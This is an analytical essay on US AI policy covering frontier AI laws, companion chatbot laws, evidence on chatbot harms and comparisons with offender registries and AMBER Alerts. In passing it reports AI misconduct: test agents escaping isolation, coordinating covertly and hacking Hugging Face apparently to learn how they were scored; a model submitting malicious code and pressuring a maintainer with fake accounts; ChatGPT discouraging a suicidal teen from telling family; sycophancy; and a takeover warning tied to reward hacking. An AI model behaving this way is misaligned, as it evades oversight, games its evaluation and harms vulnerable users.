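Legislators passed the laws on frontier models without a named victim to prompt them. California's SB 53 covers catastrophes such as the creation of a weapon of mass destruction, and incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. No model had caused such harm when legislators passed the law.

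SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a stricter frontier AI bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and after they reported in June 2025, Wiener reworked SB 53 to concentrate on transparency. Newsom signed it that September. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law almost exactly.

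Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that adds yearly outside audits from 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one, saying that a few large states could set a national standard.

A law can still pass without a victim if experts and a determined legislator have a draft ready and the companies find it tolerable. But it took California two attempts, the successful bill was much weaker than the first, and only states under Democratic control have followed. California's 1947 sex offender registration law also passed without a famous crime behind it, and few states copied it for forty years.

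### The Hugging Face break-in

Frontier AI had its famous incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

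| Date | Proposal or action |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act |
| 4 June 2026 | Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, publish a draft federal AI law |
| By 6 July 2026 | Illinois legislators pass their frontier bill |
| **July 2026** | **OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face** |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a co-sponsor |
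| 16 September 2026 | Campaign groups ask the Senate for binding safety standards |
| 29 September 2026 | AI executives sign a safety accord with Trump |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the break-in |
| By 4 December 2026 | MONITOR Act, draft SAFE AI Act and revised FRONTIER Act are before Congress |

All three state laws and the first Obernolte and Trahan draft took shape before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act came during or after it, but Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists transparency, audits and incident reports among the Act's main requirements, and state legislators had already adopted all of these. This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window well, since the solutions existed before the problem became famous.

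The incident's influence is easier to see in what politicians were willing to accept. In June the draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December there were three serious federal bills, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than any of the earlier proposals by requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model.

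Nobody can separate the effect of the break-in from the effects of other events in those months. The campaign groups' letter, ARI (2026), cites both "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and the accounts of whistleblowers. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI company, with a public warning about human extinction, and the company's chief executive called on the industry to slow down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres mattered a lot to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

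Alarm about AI has not yet produced a federal law. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. New Jersey passed Megan's Law within three months of the murder, while Congress has passed no AI safety law in the nearly five months since the break-in. One difference may be that the victim was a software company, which attracts less sympathy than a child. But Congress has not passed a chatbot law either, and the federal Megan's Law took almost 22 months.

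The quickest responses used powers officials already had. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The White House, through a group called the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Many victims, few laws

The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows bills in five states that lead on AI law. On 3 August it listed four enacted laws, all about AI developers or safety checks on AI, and none under consumer protection, employment or health care. The failed bills included New York bills on lending software and tenant screening, an Illinois bill against setting prices from people's personal data, and a Virginia bill that required a person to approve credit refusals. The tracker covers only selected bills,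 and California's legislature was still in session, but the pattern agrees with Brennen's.

Hiring software affects far more people than companion chatbots have been shown to harm. In a discrimination lawsuit, the software company Workday told a federal court that employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. That figure does not show how many rejections were unfair. Some evidence of bias comes from a 2024 experiment in which Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan at the University of Washington had three AI language models match résumés to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests. New York City adopted the country's first law on bias in hiring software in 2021, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), but few places have copied it.

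Software can also wrongly accuse people on a large scale. Between 2013 and 2015 a Michigan computer system accused about 40,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93 per cent were wrong. Some of the accused lost wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt. The software was older than today's AI, but it made the kind of error covered by the automated-decision bills that keep failing.

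A named victim is not always enough to produce a law. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who used a housing voucher, lost a flat because SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score, although she had years of good references from a landlord. She settled her lawsuit in 2024 for about $2.3 million. The case drew national coverage, but it did not lead to many bills, as Sewell Setzer's death did. Part of the reason may be that housing law already forbids discrimination, whether a person or a program is responsible, so she could sue without an AI law.

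Health insurance is an exception among automated decisions. States passed at least six laws in 2026 to restrict insurers' use of AI, some of them about software that denies treatment. Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington each passed one. People readily sympathise with patients and blame insurers.

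## Whether alarm about AI is out of proportion to the harm

Companion chatbots are a good test of whether alarm about AI is a moral panic, because they were a leading subject of state AI bills in 2026, partly as a result of publicised deaths. Of the five criteria for a moral panic, only disproportionality distinguishes it from justified alarm, and judging that requires knowing roughly how much harm chatbots do.

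### Three deaths

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother's lawsuit came before most of the chatbot bills. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who also talked to Character.AI chatbots, had died three months earlier, but her family did not sue until September 2025.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT, a general assistant that OpenAI does not market as a companion. He signed up for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025, according to the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

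*Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, presents the New York and California chatbot laws of 2025 as a response to the Setzer and Raine cases. That is only partly right, because New York enacted its law before Adam Raine's parents sued, and their case could have influenced only the last weeks of California's bill. Later lawsuits also concerned adults. *OpenAI faces 4 wrongful death lawsuits*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, covers seven suits against OpenAI, four of them over the deaths of people aged 17 to 48.

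The families' claims that a chatbot contributed to these deaths are allegations, but the Raine case is stronger evidence than most anecdotes because a record of the conversations survives. ChatGPT failed at something its maker wanted it to do. The record cannot show whether Adam Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

### Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility

People are worried about AI, though polls provide less evidence about chatbots in particular. JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites surveys in which 60 per cent of Americans wanted government regulation to stop AI causing harm and 40 per cent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Teenagers were more evenly divided about chatbots, with 31 per cent expecting a positive effect, 26 per cent a negative one and 34 per cent an equal mix. None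 of these figures shows whether worry about chatbots has grown, as the concern criterion requires. The surge in chatbot bills is better evidence of growing worry.

Most of the hostility is directed at companies. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 filed separate suits but shared lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), which also counts five private complaints from the same week. On the day of the eight suits, a larger group of attorneys general told a bankruptcy court that Character.AI's maker had marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Some people are angry at AI in general. Luccioni and LaCroix describe students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies and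 activists throwing acid-filled balloons at a data centre in Amsterdam. Chatbot users have mostly met with sympathy, so nobody has cast them as folk devils.

There is also wide agreement that the problem is real. Democratic and Republican attorneys general signed the bankruptcy filing. Specialists are concerned about "AI psychosis," a popular term for delusions that begin or deepen during heavy chatbot use, though the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* says it is not a clinical diagnosis. Most of the digital psychiatry specialists surveyed in JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* rejected the term as a diagnosis but took the underlying concerns seriously.

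The alarm has not been volatile so far. Two years after the first lawsuit, plaintiffs were still filing new ones, including one announced in October by the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) over the death of a 15-year-old. Character.AI's maker has filed for bankruptcy, but the alarm had already shifted to ChatGPT. It may last as long as the alarm over social media, which led more than 1,400 American school districts to sue the platforms. But it could still fade, so the volatility criterion is hard to apply now.

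### What studies of users have found

Companion chatbots had little effect on average in a three-week randomized experiment. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the chatbot Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ measurably in loneliness, in social health (a scale that includes whether people feel they belong in their community) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week and again after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

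Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano consider this a possible cause for concern, but these participants also rated the effects as more positive. The researchers did not assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike, so they can't tell whether this perception caused the effects.

With about 78 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people vary). It could not have measured rare disasters. If one user in 1,000 had a severe crisis, there would be a 92 per cent chance of seeing none in the chatbot group. The trial also included no children. The trial is fair evidence against the claim that a few weeks with a chatbot makes ordinary adults much lonelier, but it has almost no bearing on the deaths.

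Flattery by chatbots, which researchers call sycophancy, seems to do some harm. JCOTS describes an experiment with a representative sample of 3,000 people, in which those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot found that dealing with people afterwards took more effort and were less satisfied with their social lives. This is evidence that sycophancy caused these effects, though they are mild.

The evidence that heavy ChatGPT use harms people is only a correlation. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used it for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or people who were already unhappy may have used ChatGPT more.

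One study that JCOTS cites examined more than 390,000 chat messages from 19 people who said that long chatbot use had severely harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 per cent. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the percentages do not apply to users in general.

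*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises *New York Times* interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, who described some benefits but far more problems. But therapists mostly see people who are already unwell, and would not see anyone whom a chatbot helped enough to avoid therapy. The benefits are also uncertain. In a study of chatbots trained to treat mental illness, depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

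Chatbots have also changed since the best-known cases. In October 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By the company's own standard, 91 per cent of the answers were acceptable, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than the model it replaced, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

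### What a million users a week can and cannot show

People arguing about the scale of the harm often cite Hill and Valentino-DeVries's count of nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that is about one in 16 million. But the count covers only cases that reporters uncovered, so the true number must be higher, and nobody knows by how much.

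OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15 per cent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same totals.

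These numbers need to be compared with a base rate, the rate to expect if chatbots had no effect. National statistics do not give a weekly rate. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that 3.8 million American adults, or about 1.5 per cent, made a suicide plan in 2022. The share in any one week depends on how long each person's planning lasted. If it lasted a single week, the weekly share would be 1.5 per cent divided by 52, or about 0.03 per cent. The table shows the share for other durations.

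| Weeks of planning per person per year | Share of adults in a given week | Equivalent among 800 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 230,000 |
| 5 | 0.14% | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 0.29% | 2.3 million |
| **OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT users** | **0.15%** | **1.2 million** |

OpenAI's share is therefore about what would be expected from the American survey if planning lasted five weeks and everyone who made a plan told ChatGPT about it. Many people would not tell a chatbot, so an equal share might mean that ChatGPT users are in more distress than other people. But the two figures measure different things, because the survey counted adults in one country who said they had made a plan, while OpenAI used software to look for signs of planning or intent among users worldwide.

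The software also makes mistakes, and when the thing it looks for is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 0.05 per cent of users are planning suicide, and the software flags all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would then flag about 0.15 per cent of users, and two-thirds of them would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its system produces some false positives and that small differences in measurement can change the figures a great deal. The software must also miss people who do not mention their plans.

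Even an accurate comparison would not show how ChatGPT affects people. The share could be high because people in distress turn to a chatbot when nobody else is awake, or low because they don't confide in it. If ChatGPT caused 1,200 people a week to begin suicidal planning, that would be a terrible harm, but it would raise the share only from 0.15 to 0.15015 per cent. If it instead talked 12,000 people out of it, the share would fall by 0.0015 percentage points. Nobody could detect either change in OpenAI's figures.

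Individual deaths are also hard to attribute to chatbots. About nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, so among 800 million people there would be about 72,000 suicides a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of those people would have used it shortly before they died. Recent use is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot contributed, which is why the content of the Raine conversations matters so much.

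Companies could produce better evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI tested several versions of its model on groups of users and chose one that made people more likely to return each day, although the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it too eager to please. OpenAI withdrew that version within days, after users complained about its flattery. If the company had also compared how many people in each group later showed signs of distress, it would have had something close to a clinical trial, but it was not yet searching conversations for such signs.

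### Four views of the alarm

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, thinks legislators are overreacting to a real problem. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) describes a "legislative reflex" to protect children from every new technology, but accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for rules. ITIF favours crisis referrals, better parental controls and more research. It opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and the "addiction" narrative.

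This approach suits the evidence in some ways. Guingrich and Graziano's trial offers no support for sweeping restrictions on adults, and a ban could cut some people off from help. Shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, according to ITIF. But research has not established the benefits of chatbots more firmly than the harms. ITIF also tells legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy", although sycophancy is one of the better-documented problems. OpenAI traced its April 2025 sycophancy failure to training that gave too much weight to replies users liked.

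JCOTS thinks Virginia should pass a law even though the causal evidence is thin. It argues that the extreme harm to some users is observable, that voluntary promises did little to make social media safer, and that legislators can require companies to release the information researchers lack. It draws on advice given to the British government about social media, that harm to identifiable individuals has been enough to justify rules for other unsafe products.

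But the harms behind other product safety rules often have a clearer cause. Chemists could identify the poison in the elixir that killed 105 Americans in 1937, whereas suicide usually has several causes. The JCOTS argument also shows only that some law is justified, not that a particular law will work. Megan Kanka's murder was thoroughly documented, yet public registration did little for children like her. JCOTS recognises part of this problem, since it warns about untested solutions and wants legislators to review any law they pass.

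Luccioni and LaCroix agree that there is a panic about AI, but they think AI companies encourage it. They argue that executives who warn that AI could destroy civilisation are also advertising its power, and that these warnings distract from pollution, surveillance and lost jobs. They call this an inversion of the classic panic, because the people raising the alarm are selling the thing they warn about. They also cite research suggesting that people often exaggerate the risk that companion chatbots will replace human relationships, which is consistent with the three-week trial.

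The financial motive is plausible, but it does not make the warnings false, and some come from people with nothing to sell. Legislators have passed dozens of laws on deepfakes, while only three states have frontier AI laws, which suggests that talk of catastrophe has not distracted them from present harms. Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger objection, that talk of "rogue" AI can excuse ordinary corporate failures, and they give the Hugging Face break-in as an example. In that case, though, the excuse has not stopped California from suing OpenAI.

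Some researchers believe the catastrophic risk is real. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, *Forbes Australia* reported. The worry is that training rewards models for getting high scores instead of helping people, so they learn to cheat. The incidents of 2026 partly fit this worry. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. That same month, according to the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model in a test submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

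These incidents make it hard to dismiss dangerous behaviour by AI agents as fiction. They do not show how likely a catastrophe is, because neither came close to being one and there are no recorded catastrophes to count. If an event causing $1 billion in damage, California's threshold, has a yearly chance of 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is $10,000. People who disagree about the chance will therefore disagree about what response is proportionate. The response so far is mainly three state laws that require plans, reports and audits. That would be a very small response to a risk as high as Christiano estimates, and it is hard to call it a panic even if the risk is much lower.

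The alarm about chatbots replacing friends therefore looks exaggerated for adults, at least over a few weeks of use. The alarm about rare crises is based on real cases, but nobody can yet say whether it is proportionate, so legislators have to decide what to do without knowing.

### Whether to wait for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) does not object to evidence, but it argues against waiting for a high standard of proof. Such a standard favours inaction, it argues, because the people who could supply the proof often have reasons not to. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on a disaster that has never happened, as was the case for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which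 flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare this with recent statements about AI, including one by members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047. They also found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed their ties to AI businesses.

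To deal with weak evidence, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules now, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States one. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, consists mostly of process rules.

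The main historical examples are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and in each case the warnings proved right. Offender registries are a useful counterexample, partly because they began as something like a process rule, requiring offenders to give the police an address, and became much harsher.

Casper and colleagues expect the objection that modest rules lead to harsher ones, and reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. But sex offender registries grew differently. Congress expanded them in the names of murdered children, and judges defended them with the unsupported 80 per cent figure.

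A process rule also helps only if it collects the right data, as the factories' pollution reports did and the registries' lists of names and addresses did not.

The comparison has limits, because registration burdens individuals and their families, while a company that has to write a safety report bears a much smaller burden relative to its means. The people asking for delay also differ, since tobacco companies profited from it and most critics of registries had little to gain.

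Proof that notification worked or failed would have taken years, and registries do not show that legislators should have waited for it. But legislators could have checked the facts behind notification in weeks. In 1950, Sutherland had already questioned the belief that sex offenders almost always reoffend, and police records could have shown how few people arrested for sex crimes had a previous conviction for one. Legislators considering a chatbot bill could similarly check which products the victims had used, what the chatbots had written and whether the proposed rule would have changed those responses.

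Virginia has come close to doing this. After two chatbot bills failed there in 2026, legislators sent them to JCOTS for study, Kira Allmann told Hendrix. The study found that separate rules for companion products would make little sense, because people also use general assistants for companionship. Adam Raine's case fits that finding.

California's first chatbot law requires companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Like OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, that figure will count people who showed signs of distress but won't measure whether the chatbot made them better or worse. Companies already compare versions of a chatbot to see which one brings users back more often. A law could require them to compare users' distress across versions too and publish the results.

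## How outrage shapes what AI laws require

The first chatbot laws, which New York and California passed in 2025, mostly require companies to show users messages, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not human. They do not require companies to compare users' distress. A legislator can describe a required message in one sentence, and a parent can check that it appears. A rule about how companies train chatbots is harder to explain, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company obeys it.

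Publicised deaths increase demand for visible remedies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), bereaved parents testified before state legislatures and the US Senate, and most of that year's proposals focused on transparency, safety protocols and protecting young people.

Dickinson finds a similar preference in early elevator laws, which focused on the machinery and the operators. In 1919 New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. and required employers to give them seats. The governor said the law would protect women's health, but some women complained that its real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

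### AMBER Alerts and crime control theatre

The criminologist Timothy Griffin and his co-author Monica Miller use the term "crime control theatre" for visible measures that appear to prevent crime but don't measurably do so. Their main example is the AMBER Alert, an emergency message that asks the public to look for an abducted child.

AMBER Alerts began after someone abducted and murdered nine-year-old Amber Hagerman in Arlington, Texas, in 1996. A local resident suggested that radio stations broadcast the details of abductions so that listeners could send tips to the police. Congress made the alerts a national system in 2003, and they now also appear on phones and road signs.

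Griffin, Williams and Kadleck (2022), in *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, used press reports to study 472 alerts from 2012 to 2015. The best predictor of a child's safe return was the abductor's relationship to the child. Cases in which an alert helped to find a child were usually similar to those in which a child came home unharmed without the alert's help, which suggests that most of the children whom alerts helped to find were in little danger.

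Alerts are also often too slow for the cases that inspired them. According to FBI research cited by NBC Connecticut, 74 per cent of abducted children who are murdered die within three hours. In 2023, 60 per cent of alerts with a known time went out after more than three hours. Police need a useful description too, which they may lack in the worst cases. That October, Wisconsin officials refused an alert for five-year-old Prince McCree because they knew too little about the suspect. His body was found the next day.

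The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children credits AMBER Alerts with 49 of the 183 recoveries in 2023, including 11 cases in which the abductor let the child go after learning of the alert. The centre's John Bischoff says that more than 1,200 recovered children would disagree with the critics. By the end of 2025 the official count of recovered children had reached 1,312, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *AMBER Alert*, but that total does not show how many of them were in danger. Relatives committed 59 per cent of the abductions behind the 2023 alerts, though relatives can be dangerous too. CBS News reports that parents murdered two of the children named in Texas alerts over about five years.

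Rare rescues could still justify the system, because each alert takes very little of each recipient's time. If each of the 185 alerts in 2023 took five seconds from five million people, the total would be about 1.3 million hours, worth $26 million at $20 an hour. American agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so saving three children a year would cover the cost. Griffin's data don't show that alerts save that many, but they don't rule it out either, because a few real rescues among 49 successes would hardly change the averages.

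The alerts may also do less obvious harm. *Fear Hype and Stereotypes Dangers of Overselling the AMBER Alert Program* argues that they lead parents to believe the government has child abduction under control and draw attention away from abductions by relatives, which are far more common. Even so, rare rescues are a stronger argument for AMBER Alerts than for public sex offender registries, which heavily burden the people listed. Chatbot notices also impose little burden, so a small benefit could justify them. The greater risk is that legislators will think a notice has solved the problem.

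### The standard chatbot law, clause by clause

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) groups the clauses that recur in chatbot bills. The table shows how California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) and New York's companion law, part of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), deal with six common subjects. It describes the laws as first passed, before both states added stricter rules in 2026.

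| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | For known minors, and for anyone if a reasonable person could be misled | For everyone, at the start and every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Self-harm | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect warning signs and refer users to crisis services |
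| Sexual content | Limits on images and on directly urging sexual conduct, for known minors | None |
| Age checks | None | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

The notice is meant to stop people from becoming attached to a machine that they mistake for a person. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, trace this worry to Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot whose users reacted to it emotionally. But they cite research showing that people can know a chatbot is not human and still respond to it emotionally. They think the notice is cheap and may help some users, but that it is too weak on its own. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so he probably knew without a notice that it was not a person.

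Break reminders are meant to help because long conversations may be riskier, as ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in them. But a reminder that appears only after three hours can miss heavy use. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening spends 17.5 hours a week on it, and would never see a reminder if each evening counted as a new conversation. The reminder is also easy to ignore. A later California bill proposed default limits for children of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). ITIF opposes legal time limits and would leave the decision to parents.

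The self-harm protocol could prevent deaths most directly, because it applies when a user mentions suicide. Even ITIF, which opposes much of the rest of the standard law, supports it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 suggest that companies can reduce bad answers about self-harm.

But a referral to a crisis line may not be enough. ChatGPT sometimes referred Adam Raine to one, and he still died. Neither law sets a minimum success rate, so a company could comply with a protocol that misses many warning signs. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI has gone further than either law requires. It can move a distressed user to a less emotive model and alert parents who have linked their account to their child's. OpenAI says the main difficulty is detecting distress reliably.

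California's limit on sexual content requires a company to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from showing a minor sexual images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Companion chatbots communicate mainly in words, and a written sexual role-play may do neither of these things. Sewell Setzer died after a long romantic exchange with a chatbot, and the clause may not cover conversations like his, which made the subject famous. It could still reduce children's exposure to sexual images, which is a different harm.

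Age checks would determine who gets the extra protection. California's rules for minors apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, and the law does not require it to find out. A company that asks fewer questions about age may therefore have fewer duties. New York mostly avoids the problem by protecting users of every age.

Every available age check has drawbacks. Children can lie when asked for their birthday, while identity checks are more accurate but collect sensitive documents and exclude adults who have none. OpenAI estimates age from how people use their accounts. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software recognises 90 of them but mistakes 5 per cent of the 900 adults, or 45 people, for minors. One in three of the people it restricts would be an adult. OpenAI lets such adults prove their age with a selfie. ITIF would instead let parents mark a device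 once, so that every app and website could recognise it as a child's. This would collect less information but depend on parents using it.

The right to sue is meant to make companies obey the other clauses. Under the California law, a company that failed to protect 10,000 children could owe at least $10 million if every child could prove an injury. In New York, the maximum penalty for one continuing violation is about $5.5 million a year, whatever the number of users. Only the attorney general can sue under New York's law, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms, although Fraser and colleagues describe both laws as letting victims sue. Private lawsuits do not depend on a busy state office, but they take families' time and money and cause them distress. Proving that a missing notice caused an injury would also be hard.

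### Which chatbots count as companions

People use general assistants for companionship, so a law limited to companion chatbots can miss the product that caused the harm. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, but only if they remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that never asks such questions would fall outside the law, even if a user confided in it every night.

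New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" research, technical help or efficiency, while California exempts only systems used solely for those purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT, but that New York's might not. If they are right, New York's law might not have applied to Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT.

A broad definition can cover too many products. Before California's bill passed, Robert Boykin of the trade group TechNet told legislators that it would cover general systems such as Google's Gemini, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives another example, a hotel's virtual concierge that tries to keep guests talking. The law exempts customer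 service bots, but a concierge that remembers returning guests and chats about their lives may do more than customer service.

Australia has largely avoided this question. Its online safety code applies to services that can generate or give access to harmful material, whether or not people treat them as friends. It therefore covers ChatGPT and companion apps, but also file-hosting services such as Dropbox, and it has few rules about unhealthy attachment. Legislators could combine the two approaches by applying the self-harm protocol to every chatbot that holds open-ended conversations, and the rules about attachment only to those that simulate relationships. That would cover the conversations at issue in the Raine case without regulating hotel chatbots as companions.

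### What companies asked for

SB 243 became weaker on its way through the legislature. Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium looms* (2025) described a June 2025 version that would have stopped companies from using chatbots to boost user engagement. The final law kept the notices shown to users but dropped this rule, which would have addressed a likely cause of heavy use. Governing reported that the bill had narrowed considerably and lost supporters as a result. But the companies did not get everything they wanted, because the final definition of covered chatbots still seems to include general assistants.

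California legislators also passed a stricter bill that year, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. Technology groups preferred SB 243, according to LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025), and Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064. Early in 2026, OpenAI and AB 1064's sponsor, the children's charity Common Sense Media, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They paused it after child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to the fact that it bypassed the legislature.

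Company influence may have been more direct in other states. In March 2026 the AI news site Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with a law that Oregon had just passed. All six closely resembled Oregon's law but differed from it in the same ways. Five of the six exempted chatbots built into another service, which could have excused companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also limited lawsuits, in some cases to those brought by the attorney general, and restricted when a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's bill applied its rules for children only to account holders, so a child using a chatbot without an account would get no extra protection.

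Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove that Google wrote the bills. Google and the bills' sponsors did not answer Transformer's requests for comment. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill and said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The group objected to the clauses on known children, which it said could force companies in Hawaii to verify ages or collect too much data about users. McQue's investigation of Google's drafting, which NPR published in September, also points to company influence.

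Company involvement does not always weaken a law. Australian companies wrote the first draft of their country's code, but a regulator had to approve it and can enforce it with fines of up to A$49.9 million. Fraser and colleagues think this arrangement is better balanced than the laws of California and New York, though one of the researchers is an honorary adviser to the regulator. Companies often know best what is technically possible, but legislators need someone who can recognise a self-serving draft and reject it. A state legislator rushing to pass a bill before the session ends may have no such person.

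### Whether general law is enough

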